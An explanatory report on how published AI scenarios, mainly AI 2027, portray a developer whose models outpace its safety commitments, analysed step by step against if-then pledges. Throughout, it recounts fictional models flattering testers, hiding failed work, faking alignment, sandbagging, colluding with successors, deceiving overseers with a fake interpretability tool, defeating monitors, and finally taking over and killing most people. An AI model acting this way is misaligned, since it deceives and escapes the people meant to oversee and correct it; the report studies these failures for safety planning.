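# How published AI scenarios portray developers whose models gain capability unexpectedly

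## What are AI scenario narratives, and what is an if-then commitment?

An AI scenario narrative is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future for artificial intelligence, which its writers publish so that readers can judge how plausible it is. Forecasters and AI safety researchers have published such stories since 2021. Many centre on a developer, or lab, which is a company that trains the most capable AI models. They follow what the company does after its newest models turn out far more capable than its staff expected.

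An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated protective step, such as pausing, if a model reaches a stated capability. Real developers have made these commitments, and the narratives are one way to think through what would happen to such a promise once a model reached that capability.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it builds AI that speeds up AI research. The story moves in steps of several months at first, then month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). He and his co-authors concede that it got many things wrong, but consider it a success overall because it predicted developments such as sweeping export controls on AI chips.

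### Narratives, forecasts and games

A probability forecast gives a likelihood or a date for an event but doesn't describe how the event would come about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a typical example, an expert survey whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. (Their review comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and language models did most of the drafting under human direction.) Sarma and colleagues add that framing the question differently can move such a date by ten to 15 years. They consider it a deeper problem that a probability alone gives decision-makers little indication of whether any particular action would change it.

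A narrative describes the steps that lead to an outcome, including who learns what, who decides, and what a rival is doing meanwhile. Each added step makes the whole story less likely to happen as written. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. Almost no detailed story will come true in full, but that alone is a poor reason to reject one. It makes more sense to ask whether each step follows from those before it.

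Kokotajlo and his co-authors state on the *AI 2027* website that their goal is predictive accuracy, a stricter standard than plausibility, and that the story is not a recommendation. When OpenBrain does something alarming, they are forecasting that conduct, and they say they do not endorse many of the choices in the story. To clear up confusion about the date, they explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster may think 2027 likelier than any other single year and still put most of the probability after it. So a reader who expects AGI around 2030 may not disagree with them by much.

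Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts should work like defence planning, in which planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding without first agreeing on how probable they are.

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which people act as companies, governments and AIs through a developing crisis. Nobody writes the ending beforehand, so the players can come up with moves a lone author would have missed, though the result also depends on who takes part. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*, but its authors chose every character's move in the finished story.

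### Why a new model can surprise the people who train it

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The network first learns to predict text by training on roughly an internet's worth of it. The developer then trains it to respond to instructions, and later to carry out tasks such as writing software, rewarding the attempts that succeed. Developers don't program the resulting skills directly. In a passage that appears in *AI 2027*, OpenAI likens the process more to training a dog than to ordinary programming.

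The developer chooses the training tasks and the scoring, but not everything the network learns in order to score well. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example that practice in writing code and browsing the web also makes a model good at hacking, whether or not anyone wanted that. Abilities can also grow after the main training run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply later, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work out an answer.

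There is also no clear day on which training ends. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the phrase "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer, because the company in their story keeps replacing its model with newer versions, some trained on additional data and others partly retrained to fix a weakness. If the model writes a popular programming language well and obscure ones badly, the company generates practice material in the obscure ones. If it fits awkwardly into office routine, the company devises a curriculum to teach it the staff's chat program. These updates are sensible product work, but they complicate a safety promise to test a model "after training", which assumes that the model stops changing.

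Developers also try to shape how a model behaves. In *AI 2027*, the company trains its model on the Spec, a written document of goals and rules. Among real companies, OpenAI also uses that name, while Anthropic, another leading developer, calls its document a constitution. Researchers cannot look inside the model to confirm that it has adopted the Spec, so they infer this from its behavior. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developer tried to train in. Misalignment is separate from capability, and a capable model that does exactly what its users ask may still be dangerous if they want to cause harm.

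### Models that work inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, for instance to do research, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour as precautions. The stage matters because models can do AI research. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, safety researchers have worried for years that in-house models would speed up AI research until people struggled to follow it. Outsiders see only the released models, so their picture of what the company has would become increasingly out of date.

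The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research moves with AI help than without it. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier in the story is 4 for a company whose AI has taken over coding, so a year's progress takes three months.

*AI 2027* applies the multiplier only to better algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability, and attributes about half of current AI progress to them. The other half comes from having more computing power, which the multiplier does not speed up. If the two halves simply add, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast (half of 4, plus half of 1).

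The multiplier is also a relative speed, so it doesn't measure how much improvement is still possible. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a certain model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days until returns diminish. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days.

Debates about the speed of AI progress often focus on two milestones. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, also faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.

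### What an if-then commitment promises

An if-then commitment is a developer's pledge that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky describes this form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He writes as an advocate, having helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The level of ability that triggers the "then" part is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

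Karnofsky's worked example is about weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance, say over 10 per cent, of producing and releasing one. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

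If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. Someone who thinks a model will soon trigger the commitment expects real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks no model ever will expects some testing and little else.

The testing is difficult because the decisive experiment would have amateurs build actual weapons. Testers instead rely mostly on quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist. A good score is weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised similar questions. A model with a bad score might also do better with different instructions, further training or more tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends that developers leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

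He did not expect voluntary promises to keep risks low for long. He thought nobody should count on them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he looked to outside auditors and eventually regulation to do that instead. He also described an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if a competitor that has made none is close to building more capable models.

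OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is an example of a company's own if-then commitment, and it sets two thresholds. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at that level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies OpenAI's first Critical model, which, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

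The strength of the commitment depends largely on who interprets the word "sufficiently" and how. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The "then" part was also incomplete when the second version appeared. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and that its response to a High ability at AI self-improvement, the kind that drives a story like *AI 2027*, consisted of security controls. These details may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

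Other companies besides OpenAI have frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

### Four steps from a test to a pause

A promise like this can fail at any of four steps. Someone has to measure the capability, someone has to recognise that the result crosses the threshold, someone with authority has to decide to act on it, and the staff have to carry out the decision. Karnofsky raises similar worries when he asks how outsiders could know that a company ran its tests correctly, interpreted the results reasonably and put effective protections in place. The four steps are this report's own, meant as a tool for reading the stories. The decision is a separate step because the people who run the tests seldom have the authority to stop the work.

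Larkfield, an invented developer, has promised that if a model can break into well-defended corporate networks unaided, the company will stop using that model internally until it has monitoring that would catch an attempt. It tests for this ability with 40 mock networks and has set the threshold at 20 break-ins.

In March the model breaks into 12 of them. In April the engineers update the model, and in May they give it better tools. The test takes three weeks and everyone is busy, so nobody repeats it. The promise has now failed because the changed model's abilities went unmeasured, possibly without anyone acting in bad faith. Repeating the test might not be enough either. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

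Suppose the team repeats the test and the model breaks into 23 networks. An engineer objects that five of them resemble exercises on the public web, which the model may have memorised. Without those, the score is 18. The objection may be correct, but if the company accepts it, the original result stays on file and nobody treats the threshold as crossed.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees the model has crossed the threshold. The safety team recommends suspending it, but the chief executive, worried about a rival's launch in three weeks, asks for further study and lets the work continue. Larkfield has measured the model's capability and recognised that it crosses the threshold, but it fails at the decision. If its policy had an escape clause and a rival were sufficiently reckless, Larkfield could continue the work without breaking its commitment.

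Alternatively, the chief executive orders the suspension. By then, hundreds of copies of the model are running experiments and writing the company's software. Two research teams leave their copies on to finish the month's work, so Larkfield has not paused.

### The narratives and their purposes

The table lists the two endings of *AI 2027* separately because the authors wrote them for different reasons.

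| Narrative | Authors | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | A similar scenario, which the later site describes as a lower-effort one |
| *AI 2027*, main story | Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean | 3 April 2025 | A best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, aiming at predictive accuracy and to provoke debate |
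| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | The same five | 3 April 2025 | The continuation that seemed most plausible to the authors |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | The same five | 3 April 2025 | The likeliest way, in the authors' view, for humans to stay in control from the same branching point; not a recommendation |

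## How does OpenBrain respond as its models leap ahead in AI 2027?

OpenBrain makes very few formal safety promises in *AI 2027*. It agrees to share its models with a British government institute before deployment, assures officials that its models will refuse malicious requests, and late in the story agrees with the government on an emergency shutdown system. The small group allowed to know about Agent-2, its second major model, includes 15 staff from teams that run if-then commitments, like those behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Yet nobody in the story, up to the committee vote in October 2027, announces that a model has crossed a written capability threshold. The reader has to infer what a threshold would have done from what the company found in each model, who heard about it and what changed.

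Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland how literally to take the plot. Lifland answered that the team tried to give the answers it thought most likely on large questions, such as whether the models end up misaligned and how far the government gets involved, but had to fill in specifics it knew were individually unlikely. OpenBrain's overall conduct therefore deserves more attention than any one incident.

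### Agent-1: an assurance nobody could check

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. To outrun its American competitors and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, it has focused on skills that speed up AI research. Agent-1 is also good at hacking, and its wide scientific knowledge would substantially help terrorists design a biological weapon. OpenBrain reassures the government that it has "aligned" the model to refuse malicious requests.

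OpenBrain's alignment team is less confident about the model than the company was in its answer to the government. The team can't tell whether the model is firmly committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the tests can check. They catch it telling them what they want to hear, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence of a failed task to get a better rating.

The assurance also depends on the weights not being stolen, since a thief could retrain the model to comply. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Dean (2025) uses a five-level RAND scale that runs from withstanding amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. OpenBrain starts 2026 at level 2, which is enough against individual professional hackers but not against criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders. About 5 per cent of its staff work on security,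 and they are good at it, but the company mostly blocks measures that would slow research.

In early 2026, competitors catch up with OpenBrain's previous public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which has already been making the company's algorithmic research 50 per cent faster.

In a footnote, AI 2027 describes how OpenBrain cites its in-house models' skill at AI research, the same ability that safety researchers fear, as "a reason not to inform the public". From then on, more alarming findings give the company a stronger excuse for telling nobody.

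### Agent-2: a dangerous result and a cheap response

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of algorithmic progress. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts, but it only matches an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile at choosing which experiments are worth running. Each researcher now in effect manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day using data generated by the previous day's version, so test results apply to a version that is replaced within a day.

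The safety team then finds that if Agent-2 somehow escaped from the company and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use that hidden base to pursue whatever other goals it had. The team doesn't know how well it would keep this up over several weeks, and the tests don't show whether it would try. The finding would still belong on a list of thresholds for if-then commitments, because a tripwire like Karnofsky's depends on what a model can do.

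OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, and AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when it reports the decision. OpenBrain gives up very little by withholding the model. It wants Agent-2 for its own research and is still getting large gains from further training. A few months also normally pass between internal results and a public release, partly so that staff can attack the model and look for faults. Withholding Agent-2 does nothing about the danger that the safety team found, because an escape would start inside the company, where the model keeps working. By March, copies of it fill three huge data centres, producing training data day and night.

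OpenBrain limits knowledge of what Agent-2 can do to 200 of its employees and 50 government officials, though Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company also know. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on alignment. The officials include five from the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to evaluate advanced models.

OpenBrain briefs the government in February because it thinks only the executive branch could stop it, and because officials might find out anyway and be displeased. Kokotajlo gave more of the reasoning in April 2025, when the podcast host Patel interviewed him and Scott Alexander. He thought a company could probably keep the President in the dark, but that a President who then learned the truth from a whistleblower might crack down hard or nationalise the company. He guessed that the company would instead deliberately frighten the President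 with demonstrations of what might happen, and use his alarm to get red tape cut and competitors held back. Kokotajlo told Patel he thought it was bad for the President and the companies to be on the same side.

The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and the Defense Department sees a critical military advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects hacking to scare people before bioterrorism does, partly because AIs are improving so quickly at coding. The escape finding also rests on Agent-2's hacking skill. The officials in the silo know the model's full abilities, but nobody in the story proposes restricting its use inside the company. Some discuss nationalising OpenBrain, and the President settles for adding security requirements to its defence contract.

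The security changes come too late, because Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights that month. An Agent-1 copy that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the White House soon adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. This response is much faster than the response to the escape finding. The simplest robust fix would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of the data centres, but that would make large file transfers impractically slow. OpenBrain instead shuts most external connections and keeps the links between the centres that train its models, with extra monitoring and encryption.

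### Agent-3: doubters must prove their case

With thousands of Agent-2 copies working as researchers, OpenBrain makes two major advances in March and calls the resulting system Agent-3. One is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company uses far more computing power than usual on a problem, either by letting a model think for longer or by having many copies attempt it and keeping the best answer. It then trains a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process with that model.

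The other advance removes staff's best view of a model's reasoning. Earlier models reason by writing notes to themselves in ordinary text, which people can read. Agent-3 instead passes its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers, which *AI 2027* calls neuralese. A model that picks each piece of text from about 100,000 options can record log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, at a time, while a list of thousands of numbers could carry over a thousand times as much information. Staff now have to ask the model to summarise its own thoughts, or try to decode them with immature tools. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the future should look more hopeful than in its story.

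Agent-3 is also the story's superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, and the progress multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, and the rest work longer and longer hours to keep up. When they propose an idea, they may learn from the AIs that it was tried three weeks ago and looked unpromising.

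The safety team tries to align Agent-3 in April. Since OpenBrain plans to keep the model in-house, the team focuses less on stopping human misuse and more on preventing misaligned goals. It intends to train Agent-3 to follow the Spec using existing techniques, check whether this has worked, and, once convinced that it has, use the model to help align its successor.

OpenBrain's check of Agent-3 is inconclusive. The model's behaviour is consistent with having adopted the Spec, but it is just as consistent with a model that will act differently once circumstances change, or one that is plotting and waiting for its chance. The team gets worse results from models it deliberately misaligned to test its methods. These pretend to be aligned during training and testing but behave very differently afterwards, and existing techniques don't fix the worst of them. OpenBrain still moves to the next stage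 of its plan. Most people in the silo believe Agent-3 is fine because they have no specific evidence to the contrary.

AI 2027 describes the general attitude at OpenBrain as "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". Karnofsky's scheme puts the burden on the developer, which must have its safeguards in place before it may continue. Doubters at OpenBrain are also finding it harder to demonstrate a fault, because nobody can read Agent-3's reasoning and humans need several days, with help from Agent-2, to check what it does in one. When researchers train the model to be honest, it fabricates data less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more truthful or better at lying.

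### Promises that cover only released models

In AI 2027, OpenBrain had agreed to share its models before deployment with the UK's AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI, but it defined deployment as external deployment only. By May 2027 the company depends on two generations of models that it has never released, so it can leave the British government uninformed without breaking its agreement.

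In August, the White House gives its allies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, including Britain, limited use of isolated copies of Agent-3 to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. Agent-4 arrives within weeks.

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically learns of a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected company leaders to lengthen that delay once AIs were doing their research, because they feared a public backlash, competitors racing harder and being shut down. A few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest AIs were trustworthy.

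Kokotajlo proposes that companies make commitments covering the models they use internally. Once a company's models reached a stated score on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, its argument for why it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise that case openly without approval. Such a commitment could have applied to Agent-2 in January. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate this risk because China would probably know already. In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence knows about Agent-2 long before Congress or the British do.

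Meanwhile, fewer people are in a position to raise an alarm. Under the defence contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers are sidelined or fired, the sympathisers because they might become whistleblowers. Automation makes it easier for OpenBrain to do without them. Dean estimates that about 2,000 employees have access to the company's most valuable recent research secrets through 2026. He projects that firing and siloing will reduce this to 200 in 2027 and around 100 by the end of that year. One spy gets through the clearance process and keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August.

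In July, trailing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January and press for regulation to slow it down. They fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini a week before its release. One of them retrains it on public biological weapons data, which OpenBrain had kept out of Agent-3's training, and finds it frighteningly good at giving amateurs detailed instructions for designing a weapon. The government believes that terrorists would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation if they got hold of the weights. However, Agent-3-mini is extremely resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), so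 terrorists can't get much out of it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, and the release goes ahead.

The launch of Agent-3-mini is very close to Karnofsky's worked example, and OpenBrain might even meet his conditions. The model's resistance to jailbreaks would probably satisfy his condition on misuse, but his condition on theft is harder to judge. OpenBrain has since closed so many connections that copying out Agent-3, which is about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. Agent-3-mini is presumably smaller and quicker to steal. Under a real commitment, someone would have to settle whether the theft condition is met before the launch, and a week that yields only preliminary results is a poor basis for doing so. The evaluators also get the weaker model, four months after OpenBrain began working with the stronger one.

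### Agent-4 and the memo

By August the multiplier is 25, and the President has begun to ask whether the AIs are on his side. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. April's inconclusive check doesn't support an answer that firm. A small group of officials also plans for the possibility of an AI going rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency system to shut down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. This is the closest the story comes to an if-then commitment on internal use.

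Agent-4, the story's superhuman AI researcher, appears in September. A single copy running at human speed does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. Even with this many copies, research speeds up only about 50 times, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

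AI 2027 tells readers how well aligned each model is, which OpenBrain's staff do not know. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, which means it understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and will scheme to pursue them. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part aimed at honesty, and outside a few checkable subjects the process couldn't distinguish honest claims from ones that only looked honest.

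OpenBrain's staff see only indirect signs that Agent-4 may be misaligned. It does better at some alignment research when testers disturb its workings with random noise, as if it had been holding back. Tools that roughly read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Any one of these signs could be a quirk, but together they worry the alignment researchers enough to circulate an internal memo.

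A reasonable colleague could still doubt the memo, since the tools are prone to false alarms and even a misaligned Agent-4 might do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. But experiments with deliberately misaligned models have shown that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming. The servers are also less secure than they sound, because Agent-4 now handles the company's cybersecurity.

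Alexander told Patel that he expects people to explain away signs of misalignment. Ten years earlier, he said, many people would have called an AI that lied to its users proof of a serious problem. Now, he said, AIs lie to people all the time, and everyone, himself included, dismisses it because they understand how training produces it. If he is right, a commitment that relies on staff to recognise misalignment will tend to fail, because each sign comes with an innocent technical explanation.

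The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4 until it can run more tests. It wants to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a new system that is transparent and trustworthy, even if less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but all the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. They fear that pausing alone could give China the lead. At 50 times the ordinary pace, two months of work would equal a little over eight years of algorithmic progress, although AI 2027 predicts that Agent-4's research will reach diminishing returns soon. An escape clause like Karnofsky's would probably let OpenBrain refuse the request without breaking a commitment.

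In AI 2027, nobody uses the new shutdown system on Agent-4. Officials planned it for an AI that escapes and allies with a foreign power, but Agent-4 stays where it is because it can get what it wants by designing its successor. There was also no measurable threshold for "suspicious" behavior.

AI 2027 considers it very plausible that a real company would not have caught Agent-4 at all. A footnote says it is uncertain how much effort the leading company would put into catching a scheming model, or how much expertise it would have on staff. OpenBrain represents a best guess, but "it could easily be significantly more—or significantly less". A company with many more than ten alignment researchers in the silo might have turned the circumstantial signs into proof, while one with fewer might not have produced a memo.

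### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public first learns of Agent-4 and of test results on its knowledge of biological weapons, persuasive power and ability to automate most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Allied governments discover that they have been seeing obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

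In *AI 2027*, the warning signs reach people outside the silo through one employee rather than through any commitment, a few months after the project removed people it feared would leak. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about leaks in his essay for the AI Futures Project. He predicts that a President whom the company had already briefed would see a whistleblower as a traitor, and that the White House could help suppress or discredit the story. The leak has more effect in *AI 2027* because the White House is already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power.

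The White House responds by expanding OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee, where several government employees join the company's leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after OpenBrain employees protest. Kokotajlo described the committee to Patel as the product of a bargain. The President can threaten to use emergency powers to take control, and the chief executive can threaten to fight him in court and in public. To avoid that fight, they sign a contract that sets out who decides what. Some of the people judging Agent-4 are therefore the executives who chose to rely on it.

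Worried researchers at OpenBrain ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if they keep trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The government could protect that lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably require military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely.

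OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which the company gives Agent-4 additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This looks like the "then" part of an if-then commitment, since the company would be adding safeguards in response to a warning. But the alignment team's evidence suggests that an adversarially misaligned model would stay misaligned through further training without the researchers being able to tell, so more training could remove the warning signs and leave the cause in place. Monitoring would also be limited. AI 2027 calculates that if OpenBrain spent 1 per cent of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4, it could check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into its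 two endings.

### The episodes on the four steps

OpenBrain has no written threshold in the story, so "recognised" in this table means that the people in charge accepted a finding as a reason to take protective action.

| Episode | Measured | Recognised | Decision | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1's hacking and weapons knowledge, late 2025 | Known to the company | Yes, but it trusts the model's training to refuse | Release in early 2026 | Yes |
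| Agent-2's ability to escape and copy itself, January 2027 | Yes, by the safety team | Only as a reason not to release it | Withhold it and keep using it internally | Yes, until China steals the weights in February |
| Agent-3's alignment check, April 2027 | Yes, with an inconclusive result | No, because doubters bear the burden of proof | Use it to help align its successor | Yes |
| Promise to the UK institute, May 2027 | No, the institute gets no model to test | No finding to recognise | None required under the company's definition | Never comes into force |
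| Agent-3-mini's biological weapons result, July 2027 | Yes, by outside evaluators in the week before release | The government sees the danger if the weights leak | Release, relying on resistance to jailbreaks | Yes |
| Emergency shutdown system, agreed August 2027 | Suspicious signs appear in September | No, nobody treats them as the trigger | None | Never used |
| Agent-4 memo, September 2027 | Indirect signs only | By the safety team, while leaders call the evidence circumstantial | No pause | Agent-4 keeps working |
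| Oversight Committee, October 2027 | The same evidence | Disputed | Put to a vote | Depends on the ending |

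## Why does OpenBrain race in one ending and slow down in the other?

The Oversight Committee splits 6–4 in both endings of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, six members vote to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. In the slowdown ending, six vote to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people sit on the committee both times, two changed votes would account for the difference. In both endings, the members know about the same memo and have heard the same arguments, and DeepCent is two months behind.

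AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the committee members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak, the backlash and the White House's nervousness all come before the story splits, so they weigh on the committee in both endings, and no new fact explains the different vote. The members vote differently because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted a different outcome. After finishing the race ending, they returned to the same point and looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control. The narrow margin suggests that they see the choice as close, but it isn't an estimate of how often a real committee would choose caution.

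In August the White House draws up a plan to protect the American lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10. A footnote warns of a political and legal nightmare if the competitors' chief executives resisted. Nobody brings up the plan in the October debate, but in the slowdown ending the President carries out a version of it within weeks. OpenBrain has lost its lead by December 2027, as the executives who wanted to race had expected, but it is pulling ahead again by February, which they had assumed it couldn't do.

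In both endings, the committee votes without knowing whether Agent-4 is misaligned. If it votes to race, OpenBrain makes changes until the warning signs disappear, but if it votes to slow down, OpenBrain takes steps that could show whether those signs reflect real misalignment.

### Safeguards that stay in place and stop working

In the race ending, OpenBrain's official story is that added safety measures will make its AI both more capable and more trustworthy. After it edits the Spec and does some retraining with a new technique, the warning signs go away, and the company's leaders convince themselves that they have dealt with the risk. But the alignment team's experiments had already suggested that retraining can hide scheming without removing it, so the leaders can't conclude from the lack of warning signs that the AI is safe.

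Agent-4 becomes more careful, so as not to prove the worriers right. Its main job is research for its successor, Agent-5, and it has to work out how to make a new model share its maker's goals, which OpenBrain failed to do. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in the silo, plus many copies of Agent-3 that can write experiments quickly but can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Agent-4 can do most of its work in plain sight, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning it to the Spec. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

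The weaker AIs that monitor Agent-4 read most of its research, understand part of it and flag some of its lies. When staff ask for an explanation, Agent-4 tells them that the work is too complicated for humans and gives a needlessly confusing account of it. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes urgent memos, which join a large pile that the company is already ignoring. Nobody has to answer a memo or stop work until someone does, so the warnings don't slow the company down.

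Agent-5 arrives in November 2027, and OpenBrain puts it to work internally after some debate about alignment and control. Agents 2, 3 and 4 all monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent model. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. Staff can still read all the code, but they can't understand it.

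By now the committee's evidence comes mostly from the model it is supposed to judge. Agent-5 produces a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly shows what goes on inside a network. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Testing it would reassure even a careful committee member, and people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. Nothing bad has happened since the vote, so the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves the monitoring system in place. When China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning.

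In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, based on a safety case showing that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. A footnote says this safety case is true. Agent-5 won't help terrorists, but it has its own goals, which the safety case doesn't address. OpenBrain could therefore meet the misuse half of a commitment like Karnofsky's and still release the most dangerous model in the story. Superintelligent AIs write the later safety cases, and the remaining critics can only complain that these rest on subtly flawed assumptions. By then people laugh at the critics, who have repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen.

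AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.) dates the last plausible chance of human control in its race ending to December 2027. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1. Humans believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

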